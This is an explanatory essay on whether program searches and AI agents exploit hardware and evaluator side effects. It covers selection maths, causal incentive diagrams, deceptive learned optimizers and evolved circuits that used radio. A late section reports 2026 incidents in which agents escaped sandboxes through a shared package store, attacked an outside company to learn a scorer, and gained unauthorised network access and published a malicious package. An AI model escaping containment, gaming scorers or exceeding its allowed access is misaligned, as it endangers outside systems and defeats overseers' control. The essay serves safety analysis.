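
*n* = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.2 ≈ 25.2.

The effect therefore passes half the population in the 26th generation.

| Generation | Share of candidates with the effect |
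|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 5.9% |
| 20 | 27.9% |
| 26 | 53.6% |
| 40 | 93.7% |
| 50 | 98.9% |

If descendants often lose the effect, it spreads to only part of the population or dies out. If random changes destroy it in a tenth of copies, a candidate with the effect leaves 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 descendants that still have it. The effect then spreads to 40 percent of the population, where selection adds 4.4 percentage points per generation and faulty copying removes the same amount. If random changes destroy it in a fifth of copies, the figure is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the effect dies out even though it helps every candidate that has it. Random changes are more likely to destroy an effect that needs an exact sequence of memory accesses than one that any heavy calculation produces.

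These figures assume that the advantage stays at 20 percent. The equation covers only one generation, and Frank notes that it doesn't contain enough information to follow a population any further. Critics, including the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is one, but argues that it is valuable because it separates selection from every other cause of change. That defence is fair here because the equation shows what an engineer would have to measure, though it doesn't provide the measurements.

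### Drift and hitchhiking

With no feedback loop, the advantage is zero and the share changes only by *drift*, the accumulated effect of chance differences in how many descendants each candidate leaves. Drift raises and lowers the share equally on average, so the expected share stays at 1 percent. If the search continues until all candidates have the effect or none do, there is therefore a 1 percent chance that all will have it.

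Chance also matters when the effect gives an advantage. In a population of 1,000, drift typically moves a 1 percent share by about 0.3 percentage points in a generation, more than the 0.2 points that selection adds at first. Suppose each candidate's number of descendants follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with an average of 1.2 for candidates with the effect. An effect that begins in one candidate then dies out about 69 percent of the time, and one that begins in ten candidates dies out about 2 percent of the time.

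An effect can also spread because it occurs in the same program as something useful, which biologists call *hitchhiking*. If the fastest correct routine also heats the chip, heat and fitness covary positively even though the heat does nothing to improve fitness. Lenski and colleagues saw signs of hitchhiking in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. They traced the ancestry of one population's most successful program up to the point where it gained a complex new ability. Of the 18 mutations in that ancestry that lowered fitness when they appeared, 15 did so only slightly and may have spread because beneficial mutations soon followed in the same programs.

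A positive covariance therefore doesn't prove that a feedback loop exists. An engineer who finds that the programs a search selects produce more heat than the others still has to find out whether the heat contributed to their selection.

### Scores that depend only on output

Some evaluators leave no room for a feedback loop. Suppose an evaluator runs candidate *p* on the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and calculates the score from the outputs alone, using some fixed rule *g*:

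score(*p*) = *g*(*p*(*x*₁), …, *p*(*x*ₖ))

Suppose also that execution is *faithful*, meaning that the machine produces exactly the outputs the language defines and the evaluator records and compares the scores correctly. In a pure language, each candidate's score then depends only on its text and the tests, so a run's effects on the chip, the cache or the airwaves can't raise the candidate's own score or lower a rival's.

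In the search for a program that computes the spread of a list, for example, `first(sort(xs))` and `first(sort(sort(xs)))` always give the same outputs. The second may do more work and give off more heat, but on a machine that works correctly they score the same. Only drift or hitchhiking could make the extra heat more common.

The argument holds for side effects of any size, as long as execution remains faithful. A candidate that causes a memory fault in the evaluator breaks that assumption. Even on a machine without faults, several ordinary features of evaluators also let side effects affect scores.

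A time limit makes running time part of the score, even if the engineer cares only about correct outputs. If the evaluator stops every candidate after 100 milliseconds, a correct program that needs 101 milliseconds fails, but a 2 percent speedup from any source lets it pass. Using a step budget instead of a time limit avoids the problem.

A score for speed opens the path for every correct candidate, not just those near a limit. Whether the search then favours a particular side effect depends on which candidates benefit. Suppose 10 of 100 sorting routines are "heaters", each of which slows the next routine to run by 5 percent, and the evaluator runs all 100 once in random order. A routine that isn't a heater has a 10 percent chance of running immediately after one. A heater's chance is 9 percent, because it can't follow itself. The heaters' average advantage is

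(10% − 9%) × 5% = 0.05%,

which is tiny compared with timing disturbances of a few percent. If the evaluator runs each routine thousands of times in a row, a heater mostly slows itself down, and the search will select against heating. But if the evaluator compares two routines by alternating between them, every run of the rival follows a run of the heater, and the heater gains the full 5 percent. The order of the runs can matter more than the amount of heat.

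Candidates that run at the same time on one machine share its memory. A candidate that uses a lot of memory may leave its rivals too little to finish, so they fail tests they would otherwise pass. Avida includes this kind of competition by design. According to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, differences in fitness in Avida arise from competition for limited memory and processor time. An engineer who runs candidates in parallel to save time may create the same competition by accident.

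### A chess search that runs out of memory

Gwern has described how a search could learn to kill other programs through shared memory alone. The example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves and replies, using a neural network to estimate how good each position is and which branches to explore further. The tree grows exponentially with depth, so memory limits how much of it the program can examine.

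Gwern supposes that the programmer forgets to limit the size of the tree, or limits its depth but not the number of positions. The rest could happen as follows:

1. The search expands the tree very widely early in a game and uses up the machine's memory.
2. The operating system kills a program to free some memory. It may choose a different program from the one that caused the shortage, as Gwern has seen Linux do.
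3. The chess search survives and can use the freed memory.
4. With more memory, it examines more positions, evaluates them more accurately and wins more often.
5. Training strengthens the network's tendency to expand widely at first and to use the extra room later in the game.

The network has no action for ending another program and no information that other programs exist. But the complexity of the positions it receives indicates how deep in the tree they are, and so roughly how much memory the search has used. Gwern based the story on a reported case in which an evolved game-playing program won by making its opponents run out of memory.

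Gwern doubted whether the network could detect the benefit, because the improvement might look like noise in the estimated values of positions, depending on how the program grows the tree and passes results back up. Gwern expected the benefit to be detectable in related designs, where the network directly controls how the tree grows.

There are two more reasons for doubt. AlphaZero trains by playing both sides, so if both sides can use the freed memory, neither should win more often because of it. The advantage would be clearer against separate opponents with their own memory. Also, once the other programs are gone, their memory stays free for every later game, even those in which the network doesn't expand the tree widely. Wide expansion stays useful only if something restarts the other programs between games.

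Another participant in the same online discussion replied that the story depends on small details of memory management, and that a programmer who thought about those details could prevent the problem by capping the program's memory use. A cap would close this path whatever the network has learned, but the programmer has to think of memory first. The same participant noted that a proof about the chess program's source code wouldn't help, because the operating system manages the memory.

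### How far chance can reach

Even where a feedback loop exists, a blind search must first come across a program that uses it. Suppose an exploit works only if 80 particular bits of a candidate have exactly the right values. A random candidate has a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of containing it. A search that tries 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion, succeeds with a probability of about

2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰,

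which is one in 1.1 trillion. Even the random-search version of AlphaDev, with its 31 trillion programs, would have needed about 39 billion times as many to expect to find this exploit once.

The search is much more likely to find the exploit if the exploit consists of eight 10-bit parts and each part improves the score on its own. Finding each part then takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 trials, and the search keeps that part while looking for the next, so finding all eight takes about 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 trials.

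| What improves the score | Expected number of trials |
|---|---|
| Only all 80 bits together | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Each of two 40-bit parts | 2.2 trillion |
| Each of four 20-bit parts | 4.2 million |
| Each of eight 10-bit parts | 8,192 |

The table assumes that the search can change one part without damaging the parts it has already found, and that only one pattern of bits works. If a million different 80-bit patterns work equally well, the requirement falls to about 60 bits, because a million is roughly 2²⁰.

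Lenski and colleagues tested the effect of intermediate rewards by experiment. Their Avida programs earned extra processor time for performing logical operations on strings of 32 bits. The hardest operation, called EQU, marks the positions where two strings agree. The shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions, each chosen from a set of 26, which amounts to

19 × log₂ 26 ≈ 89 bits.

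EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded, even though the second group tried more programs (21.5 million on average, compared with 12.2 million).

No single intermediate step was essential. In another 360 populations, the team withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, and 34 percent still evolved EQU, compared with 46 percent when every operation earned a reward. So removing one rewarding step on the way to an exploit may not stop the search from reaching it. A search can sometimes also get past a step that lowers the score. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation that had lowered fitness just before EQU appeared.

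Competition can favour intermediate steps even if the designer doesn't reward them. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, ran a similar experiment without larger rewards for harder operations, but added parasites to half of the populations. A parasite can infect a host program if both perform the same operation, and it takes 80 percent of the host's processor time. Hosts could escape by switching to an operation that the parasites lacked, and over time these operations became more complex. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none without them. In a program search, competition between candidates for memory or processor time might likewise favour steps that nobody planned to reward.

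Without such rewards, starting close to an exploit helps less than one might expect. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) calculated how long random changes take to find a target sequence when selection gives no guidance on the way. Unless the target is extremely broad, the expected time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when the search starts only a few changes away. If a 1,000-letter sequence from a four-letter alphabet is wrong in ten places, a random change to one letter spoils a correct letter 99 percent of the time and fixes a wrong one only about 0.3 percent of the time. The sequence therefore soon drifts away from the target.

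Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that independent searches from distant starting points don't solve the problem unless there are exponentially many of them. A search can solve it by repeatedly returning to a starting point near the target. Most attempts still fail, but the number needed grows only polynomially with length. Many program searches work this way, repeatedly generating candidates from the same starting code or stored programs. If that code already contains most of an exploit, random changes may well complete it.

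A blind search should find timing effects much more easily than escapes. A routine that uses the cache slightly better runs slightly faster, so the search can improve its use of timing through many small steps, each of them rewarded. An escape through a memory fault seldom offers such steps. Activating a row of memory half as often as necessary flips no bits, and most flips crash the program or spoil its output, which lowers the score. This applies only to blind search, since a proposer with knowledge of the machine could write all the steps at once.

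### Finding incentives in a causal diagram

Covariance can't distinguish a side effect that helps from one that hitchhikes, but a causal diagram can. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use diagrams that show a decision, the *utility* it is meant to maximise, and the other relevant variables. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. In a program search, the decision is the choice of candidate and the utility is the candidate's score. The diagram for a sorting search that rewards correctness and speed includes these paths:

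- candidate → output → score
- candidate → running time → score
- candidate → heat → running time → score
- candidate → radio signal

A decision has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X*, such as heat, if its influence on *X* matters to the utility *U*. The test starts with an optimal decision and replaces *X* with *X*_d, the value *X* would have had under some other decision *d*, while the optimal decision's other effects stay the same. There is an incentive on *X* if this replacement changes the expected value of *U* for every optimal way of deciding. For heat, the test compares the best routine's score with the score it would get if the chip were as warm as another routine would have made it.

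Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on *X* if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. One half of the proof generalizes the argument about output-only scores. Without such a path, either the decision can't change *X* or *X* can't change the utility, so replacing the value of *X* makes no difference. For the other half, they showed that any diagram with such a path fits at least one system in which the incentive exists.

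In the sorting example, heat affects the score through running time, while the radio signal doesn't affect it. If the evaluator scores only outputs, running time no longer affects the score, so there is no incentive to control heat. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal decision might affect a variable in a particular way even without an incentive to do so, as happens in hitchhiking. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the approach to intention and shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving utility.

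The criterion shows where an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, so its result is the same whether the heaters' advantage is 0.05 percent or 5 percent. It also depends on a correct diagram. Before Kim and colleagues published their rowhammer results in 2014, few engineers would have drawn an arrow from reading one row of memory to the contents of the next row.

### How an outer loop restores an incentive

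A system may have an incentive and still not act on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than by chance, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. Their experiments show that a second layer of selection can reveal an incentive that the original learning method hid.

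Similar mathematics applies to the learners in these experiments, although they were not populations of programs. Frank (2025) derives a general rule for learning from the Price equation in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. As a population narrows towards a single set of values, the selection term becomes a step along the slope of performance. This is how *gradient descent*, the usual method of training neural networks, improves a model. But it follows only the slope that the algorithm calculates. If that calculation covers only the current step, a benefit that arrives later doesn't directly affect training.

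Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous choice. These are its rewards:

| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, compared with −½ for one that always defects. The team trained the learners to maximise only the current reward, so the learners should have defected, and with ordinary training they did.

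The team then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel in an *inner loop*. At regular intervals, an *outer loop* replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The outer loop judged each learner only by its reward in the last round of the interval. But a learner that had been cooperating was likely to start that round with the benefit of its previous choice, so it tended to score higher and the outer loop copied it. Large populations often learned to cooperate.

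The Price equation can help explain this result. The outer loop creates a positive covariance between cooperation and copying, while the inner loop acts through the transmission term by training each learner back towards defection. Cooperation should therefore spread more easily with less inner training between rounds of selection, and the team did find more cooperation when the intervals were shorter. They also found more in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy.

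In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged 0, so the best prediction for both was 0. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Learners with ordinary training didn't exploit this, but learners with an outer loop often did, even though it made their current predictions worse.

Such an incentive can also show up without an outer loop. *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating in three of five runs, even though the team had set it to ignore future rewards. The learner usually repeated its previous choice, so cooperating now tended to coincide with the higher reward for having cooperated before, and its estimates didn't separate the two.

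Krueger and colleagues could mostly reverse the effect by moving learners among several copies of the game, so that a learner's cooperation benefited the next one to arrive. Cooperating then no longer gave a learner an advantage over its rivals. But learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when there were ten of them and selection followed every round. The remedy also failed in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster.

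These were toy environments, and the team built the opportunity into each one. The experiments are good evidence that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

The outer loop of a program search may be a person. Suppose an engineer runs twenty searches at once, each with different settings, for a program that computes the spread of a list. The engineer scores each candidate only by its output, so side effects cannot raise its score within a search. But if the engineer keeps the settings of whichever search finishes first, a search has an advantage when its candidates slow down the other nineteen. To rule out a feedback loop, the engineer has to examine every decision about which programs and settings to keep, including decisions made by hand.

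## Programs that could use a leak deliberately

A blind search starts to favour a leak only after some candidate has used it and scored well. A program that plans can use a leak without any such earlier success, if it has enough information about the computer it runs on to predict that the leak will help.

A simple planning program has a set of possible actions and a model that predicts what each would lead to. It chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value,

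E(*U* | *a*),

where *U* measures how well the outcome suits the program's goal. Nothing in this rule depends on whether anyone has tried *a* before. A planner that could work out an 80-bit exploit from its knowledge of the machine would need one trial, compared with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ for a blind search.

A planner can also use a leak just once. If its goal is a high score, it has a reason to use the leak only if doing so affects the score. A planner with some other goal could use a leak that doesn't affect the score, and scoring programs only on their outputs gives it no reason not to.

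### Selection and foresight

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguished Level-1 from Level-2 optimization in an online discussion about AI systems that know nothing about themselves. In Level-1 optimization, a useful action happens only by chance at first but tends to recur once it has worked, which is how bacteria adapt. In Level-2 optimization, foresight makes useful actions more common from the start than they would be by chance, as it does in people.

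Byrnes also separated events in the algorithm from events in the real world. When a computer sorts a list, numbers change places in the algorithm while transistors switch in the real world. The two distinctions give four cases:

| | Paths inside the algorithm | Paths through the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating what worked | A chess program learns an opening that has won games | A search keeps a sorting routine whose reading order suits the cache |
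| Choosing by foresight | A chess program looks ten moves ahead | A program overwrites its score in memory because it predicts the result |

The relation between what an algorithm computes and the physical effects of running it is mostly arbitrary. Physically, a brilliant chess move is a pattern of switching transistors. A series of memory writes might transmit a radio message, but that effect has no meaning within the chess program. The program looks ahead only through chess positions, so searching deeper never brings the memory chips into its search.

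Byrnes concluded that a program can plan through the real world only if it has a model of that world that includes its own calculations. The disasters people usually imagine, in which a program rewrites its reward and then seizes the power supply, involve many real-world steps that would almost never occur together by chance. Byrnes accepted that Level-1 optimization can go wrong, but thought it much easier to control.

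The claim is more reassuring about escapes than about timing effects, which a search can exploit without any model. Another participant objected that the boundary between algorithm and world exists only in people's descriptions of a computer, and that an optimiser might stumble on rowhammer or a useful fan noise. Byrnes had already allowed for such accidents, so the disagreement was about how serious their consequences could be. Byrnes asked for an example that ended in catastrophe.

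### An optimiser that collects zeros

The other participant answered with a program whose only goal is to have as many zeros in memory as possible. It can read and write memory and knows about nothing else. The story then runs as follows:

1. The program sets all the memory it can reach to zero.
2. It keeps trying things, stumbles on a flaw in the operating system, and sets other programs' memory to zero.
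3. It starts using the network by accident and finds requests that bring back replies full of zeros. In effect, it is attacking other computers by flooding them with traffic.
4. The attacks spread until they disable the internet, then all radio communication, and finally produce enough radiation to kill all life on Earth.

The storyteller admitted that this takes a lot of luck, but pointed out that evolution, an equally simple process, has produced very complex results.

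How much luck it takes depends mainly on the longest step that earns no reward on the way. Suppose the program makes a million attempts per second. A step that needs 40 particular bits takes about

2⁴⁰ ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.1 million seconds,

or 13 days. A step that needs 80 takes about 38 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. Even the shorter estimate is generous, because a failed attempt to change the operating system's memory often crashes the computer, and restarting it takes far longer than a millionth of a second.

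The feedback loop in the story also has gaps. The program can already write to the memory where zeros from the network would arrive, so it could put zeros there itself. A successful flood of traffic would also stop the replies. One of the easiest ways for the program to gain more zeros is to erase itself, because its own instructions are stored in memory.

Evolution could work around such problems because it had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, and the death of one didn't stop the rest. An evaluator that restarts crashed candidates gives a search some of the same advantages. The second step of the story is therefore conceivable on a badly isolated machine that rewards every extra zero, but nothing in the story makes the last step plausible without foresight.

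### Planning programs found by search

A search that doesn't plan ahead can still produce programs that do, because planning is often a good way to get high scores. Natural selection, for example, has no foresight but produced people, who plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *mesa-optimization* for when a learned model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimiser. The model's goal may differ from the one the search rewarded.

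Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) gives a short argument for expecting a powerful program search to find harmful planners. A rich enough space of programs includes some, even if they are rare. The search returns only programs from the tiny fraction that score very well, and some of the harmful planners will be in that fraction.

A little arithmetic shows why the power of the search matters. Suppose harmful planners make up a share *r* of all programs, and the search picks at random from the best-scoring share *q*. Even if every harmful planner scores well, the chance of picking one is at most

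*r* ÷ *q*.

If *r* is one in a trillion and *q* is one in a thousand, the chance is at most one in a billion. If *q* is also one in a trillion, the upper limit is 1, so the rarity of harmful planners no longer guarantees that the chance is small.

The argument applies only if planning helps with the task and the language can express a program that plans. Twenty instructions that copy and compare registers cannot contain a model of the world, so the sorting search cannot produce a program that uses a leak deliberately. Planning is much more useful for predicting what people will write or running a city's traffic lights, and a search for programs that do these tasks would allow much more complex candidates.

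Preferring short programs may not exclude planners. A planner has to store a goal and a planning method as well as whatever the task requires, which should make it longer. But Demski argues that a program that predicts people already has to represent goals and planning, so a harmful version may need few extra instructions. It might even be possible to make any program harmful by adding a short piece of code. Nobody has proved a minimum length that would rule this out.

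Another possibility is to prefer fast programs. The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether *minimal circuits*, the smallest networks of logic gates that solve a given problem, are free of harmful planners. Intuitively, harmful planning takes extra work, so the smallest circuit should leave it out. At the extreme, a program could look up every answer in a table instead of working it out. But a table for 100-bit inputs needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so a planning method that used a trillion gates would be far smaller.

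Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that the minimal circuit for some natural task is deceptive if two conditions hold. The first is that the fastest way to solve some natural set of tasks is to run a learning procedure that finds a good method for each one. The second is that, on one of those tasks, the procedure produces a deceptive program, meaning one that performs well for now in order to pursue a different goal later. The minimal circuit would then contain the learning procedure and so produce the same behaviour.

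Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, proposed a different counterexample, in which a circuit must predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. A circuit that predicts a planning opponent well may have to contain a planner. An opponent who knows that later games will differ from the training games can also play the early ones to encourage bad habits, so that the circuit learns to imitate a player who is trying to set a trap.

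Neither argument shows that any real program search has produced a harmful planner, but both undermine the hope that choosing small, fast programs is enough to prevent one. One reader who found Hubinger's argument convincing asked whether the search for small circuits was to blame, since the deception in the example comes from the learning procedure inside the circuit.

A stricter penalty for running time may not help either. *Levin complexity* adds the length of a program in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so a program that runs 1,024 times as long counts as only 10 bits longer. An engineer can make the penalty steeper, but Demski notes that a person also does a limited amount of thinking per word or action, so a limit on work per output doesn't exclude human-like intelligence. A program that runs for months could also spread a harmful calculation thinly over that time.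 This is harder for a pure candidate, because it keeps nothing from one run to the next unless the evaluator feeds its earlier output back in.

### Hypotheses that attack the system running them

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a related danger for an AI that learns about computation by running programs and observing their outputs. If the AI assumes that running a program never has side effects, it might simulate a harmful agent that then escapes through a side effect. Kosoy calls this agent a *non-Cartesian daemon*. The name refers to Descartes's separation of mind from matter, which resembles the assumption that a computation is separate from the machine it runs on.

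A *Cartesian daemon*, by contrast, uses only the intended input and output and does harm through its answers. Demski gives rowhammer attacks that raise a model's training score as an example of the non-Cartesian kind. Pure languages and virtual machines defend only against non-Cartesian daemons.

Kosoy doesn't think that ordinary programs pose much of this danger, and considers it a reasonable approximation that running most of them does no irreversible harm. The exceptions might include code that exploits a hardware flaw. A footnote suggests slightly randomising the exact code on each run. If an exploit depends on 20 exact instructions and each has a 10 percent chance of changing to an equivalent one, the sequence survives intact with a probability of

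0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent.

Heating the chip needs no exact sequence, so randomisation would hardly affect it.

Kosoy adds that the idea may be related to *quantilization*, which means choosing at random from the best few percent of options instead of taking the very best. This keeps *q* large in the formula above, which limits the probability of choosing a harmful planner. However, the engineer gives up some of the best programs.

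In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes describes a stronger remedy that Kosoy has proposed, *homomorphic encryption*. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The stored bits then look random, and the computer can carry out the same sequence of operations whatever the data are. A planner inside the encrypted calculation would find it very hard to produce a chosen pattern of memory accesses. But the method is extremely slow, so it would be a poor choice for a search that runs millions of candidate programs. It also leaves the intended output unprotected, which Byrnes considers the harder part of the problem.

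### When a language model writes the candidates

When a language model proposes the candidate programs, the search may not need to discover a planner, because the model can already plan ahead while each candidate remains a simple calculation.

A pure language restricts what a candidate can express, but a language model writing the candidate can still use what it has learned about processors and memory faults. It can encode this knowledge in the choice of constants or the order of reads, and type checking will accept the result. A one-kilobyte candidate contains 8,000 bits, a hundred times as many as the 80-bit exploit, so it has plenty of room for such knowledge.

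The candidate may also be able to adapt to the machine it runs on. A commenter on *Side-channels* observed that integer overflow can reveal whether a system is 32-bit or 64-bit. This would be of little use in a blind search, but a model could write a candidate that behaves differently on each. Using integers of the same fixed size on every system removes this difference in overflow.

The model can also learn during the search. The evaluator may pass each candidate's running time back to the model, which then writes the next candidate. If each running time carries 6 bits of information after allowing for noise, 10,000 rounds could give the model up to 60,000 bits about how the machine responds to different programs. In effect, the model can experiment on the hardware using only candidates that obey the rules. No source here reports a model doing this to prepare an attack, but the ordinary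 task of making code faster calls for much the same experiments.

The researchers who flipped bits from JavaScript could see which reading orders worked, but a model that receives only a score and a running time would have much less information. A weak model may also know too little to do better than chance. Still, the argument that a blind search would almost never find an 80-bit exploit no longer applies, because it assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely.

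### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, planning systems acted outside the boundaries their developers intended. These systems were AI agents that had tools and ran for long periods, so they had far more freedom than a pure candidate program.

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page account on the same day as a 91-page independent analysis. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research.

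OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but their sandboxes shared a store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The store served as what Lampson called a storage channel, although its designers never intended it to keep users apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they expected from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each one. METR concludes that they seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

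As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed. Blind search can respond only to a feedback loop that exists, but these agents acted on one they had inferred from a paper. Removing a real path from side effect to score may therefore not change the behavior of a planner that doesn't know the path is gone.

METR's evidence is limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. Its review did not cover earlier incidents during training. Training may have rewarded similar cheating, so it is unclear how much the attack reflects foresight and how much it reflects past selection. But the attacking agents' detailed plans for this particular scorer are hard to explain without foresight.

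In September 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned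 task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide their actions.

These cases complicate Byrnes's condition that a dangerous planner must know its place in the world. Mythos 5 wrote that the internet around it was simulated, and Anthropic's tests only weakly suggest that its internal state differed from what it wrote. Its actions worked on real computers regardless of what it believed. A planner may need to understand accurately how its actions work without needing to believe that they are real.

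In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time that was true, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned, which supports giving candidate programs no network access. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In a program search, that concern applies mainly to the model that writes the candidates.

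## Recorded cases of search exploiting hardware and evaluators

Searches exploited their hardware and evaluators long before language models wrote candidates. The clearest hardware cases come from experiments in the 1990s and early 2000s whose candidates were electronic circuits instead of programs.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved circuits to distinguish a 1-kilohertz square wave (1,000 cycles per second) from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. A logic cell responds within nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond. An engineer would normally bridge that gap with a counter, or with a capacitor that takes a known time to discharge. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports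 that Thompson's search had neither and could use only a small corner of the chip. The search loaded each candidate circuit onto the real chip and scored its behavior.

After 5,000 generations the search found a circuit that distinguished the two waves perfectly. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson then disabled the cells that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no change, but the circuit performed worse. The likeliest explanation is some kind of electromagnetic coupling between those cells and the rest. (Popular versions of the story say that the circuit stopped working altogether, which is more than Lehman and colleagues report.)

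Nobody fully worked out how the circuit kept time. Bird and Layzell say that it contained several loops that ran without a clock, and that some analogue property, possibly stray capacitance, made its internal delays depend on the input frequency.

Although the evaluator looked only at outputs, the search still got feedback on the chip's physical delays, because the arrangement of cells affected the delays, which affected the output and therefore the score. Scoring by output alone excludes side effects only when the machine produces the outputs that the language defines. Thompson's circuits had no clock to keep the cells in step, so the configuration didn't define an output, and the result depended on the physics of that particular chip at that temperature.

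In *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman describe a similar experiment by Huelsbergen and colleagues, who evolved an *oscillator*, a circuit whose output repeatedly rises and falls. The search rewarded pulses on one pin of an FPGA. The evolved circuit produced a saw-tooth wave between about 1.5 and 3.8 volts, whereas a normal digital circuit would have produced a square wave. That chip reads voltages up to 1.5 as a 0 and voltages of 3.8 or more as a 1, so the transistors were operating mostly in the range between, which digital designers avoid but the score did not penalize. When the researchers loaded the same configuration onto another chip, the frequency changed slightly.

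### An oscillator that picked up radio

Paul Layzell also wanted to evolve an oscillator, with a target of 25 kilohertz. Conventional oscillators take their timing from a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell left them out. The search could use ten transistors, connected through a board of programmable switches. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, puts the number of switches at about 1,500, which allows roughly 10⁴⁵¹ settings. A computer could set all the switches in less than a millisecond and test the resulting circuit directly.

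Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions that rarely arise by chance. In early trials Layzell rewarded only real oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. For any output above 60 hertz, the score was

*a* + *k* × (*f*₁ ÷ *f*₂) × (*T* − |*T* − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the signal, *k* is a constant, *T* is the target frequency, and *f* is the average measured frequency. The lowest and highest frequencies measured are *f*₁ and *f*₂, so their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The last bracket is largest when *f* equals *T*. Below 60 hertz the score was just *a*. Layzell chose that limit to make sure that the search didn't earn a frequency reward for hum from the 50-hertz mains supply.

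The evaluator waited 5 milliseconds for each circuit to settle and then took 20 samples, 100 microseconds apart. The sampling lasted 2 milliseconds, enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. On an oscilloscope, their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that the waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds for the circuits to score well.

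A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuit board's copper tracks served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near and fell if that person was earthed, which confirmed how sensitive the input was.

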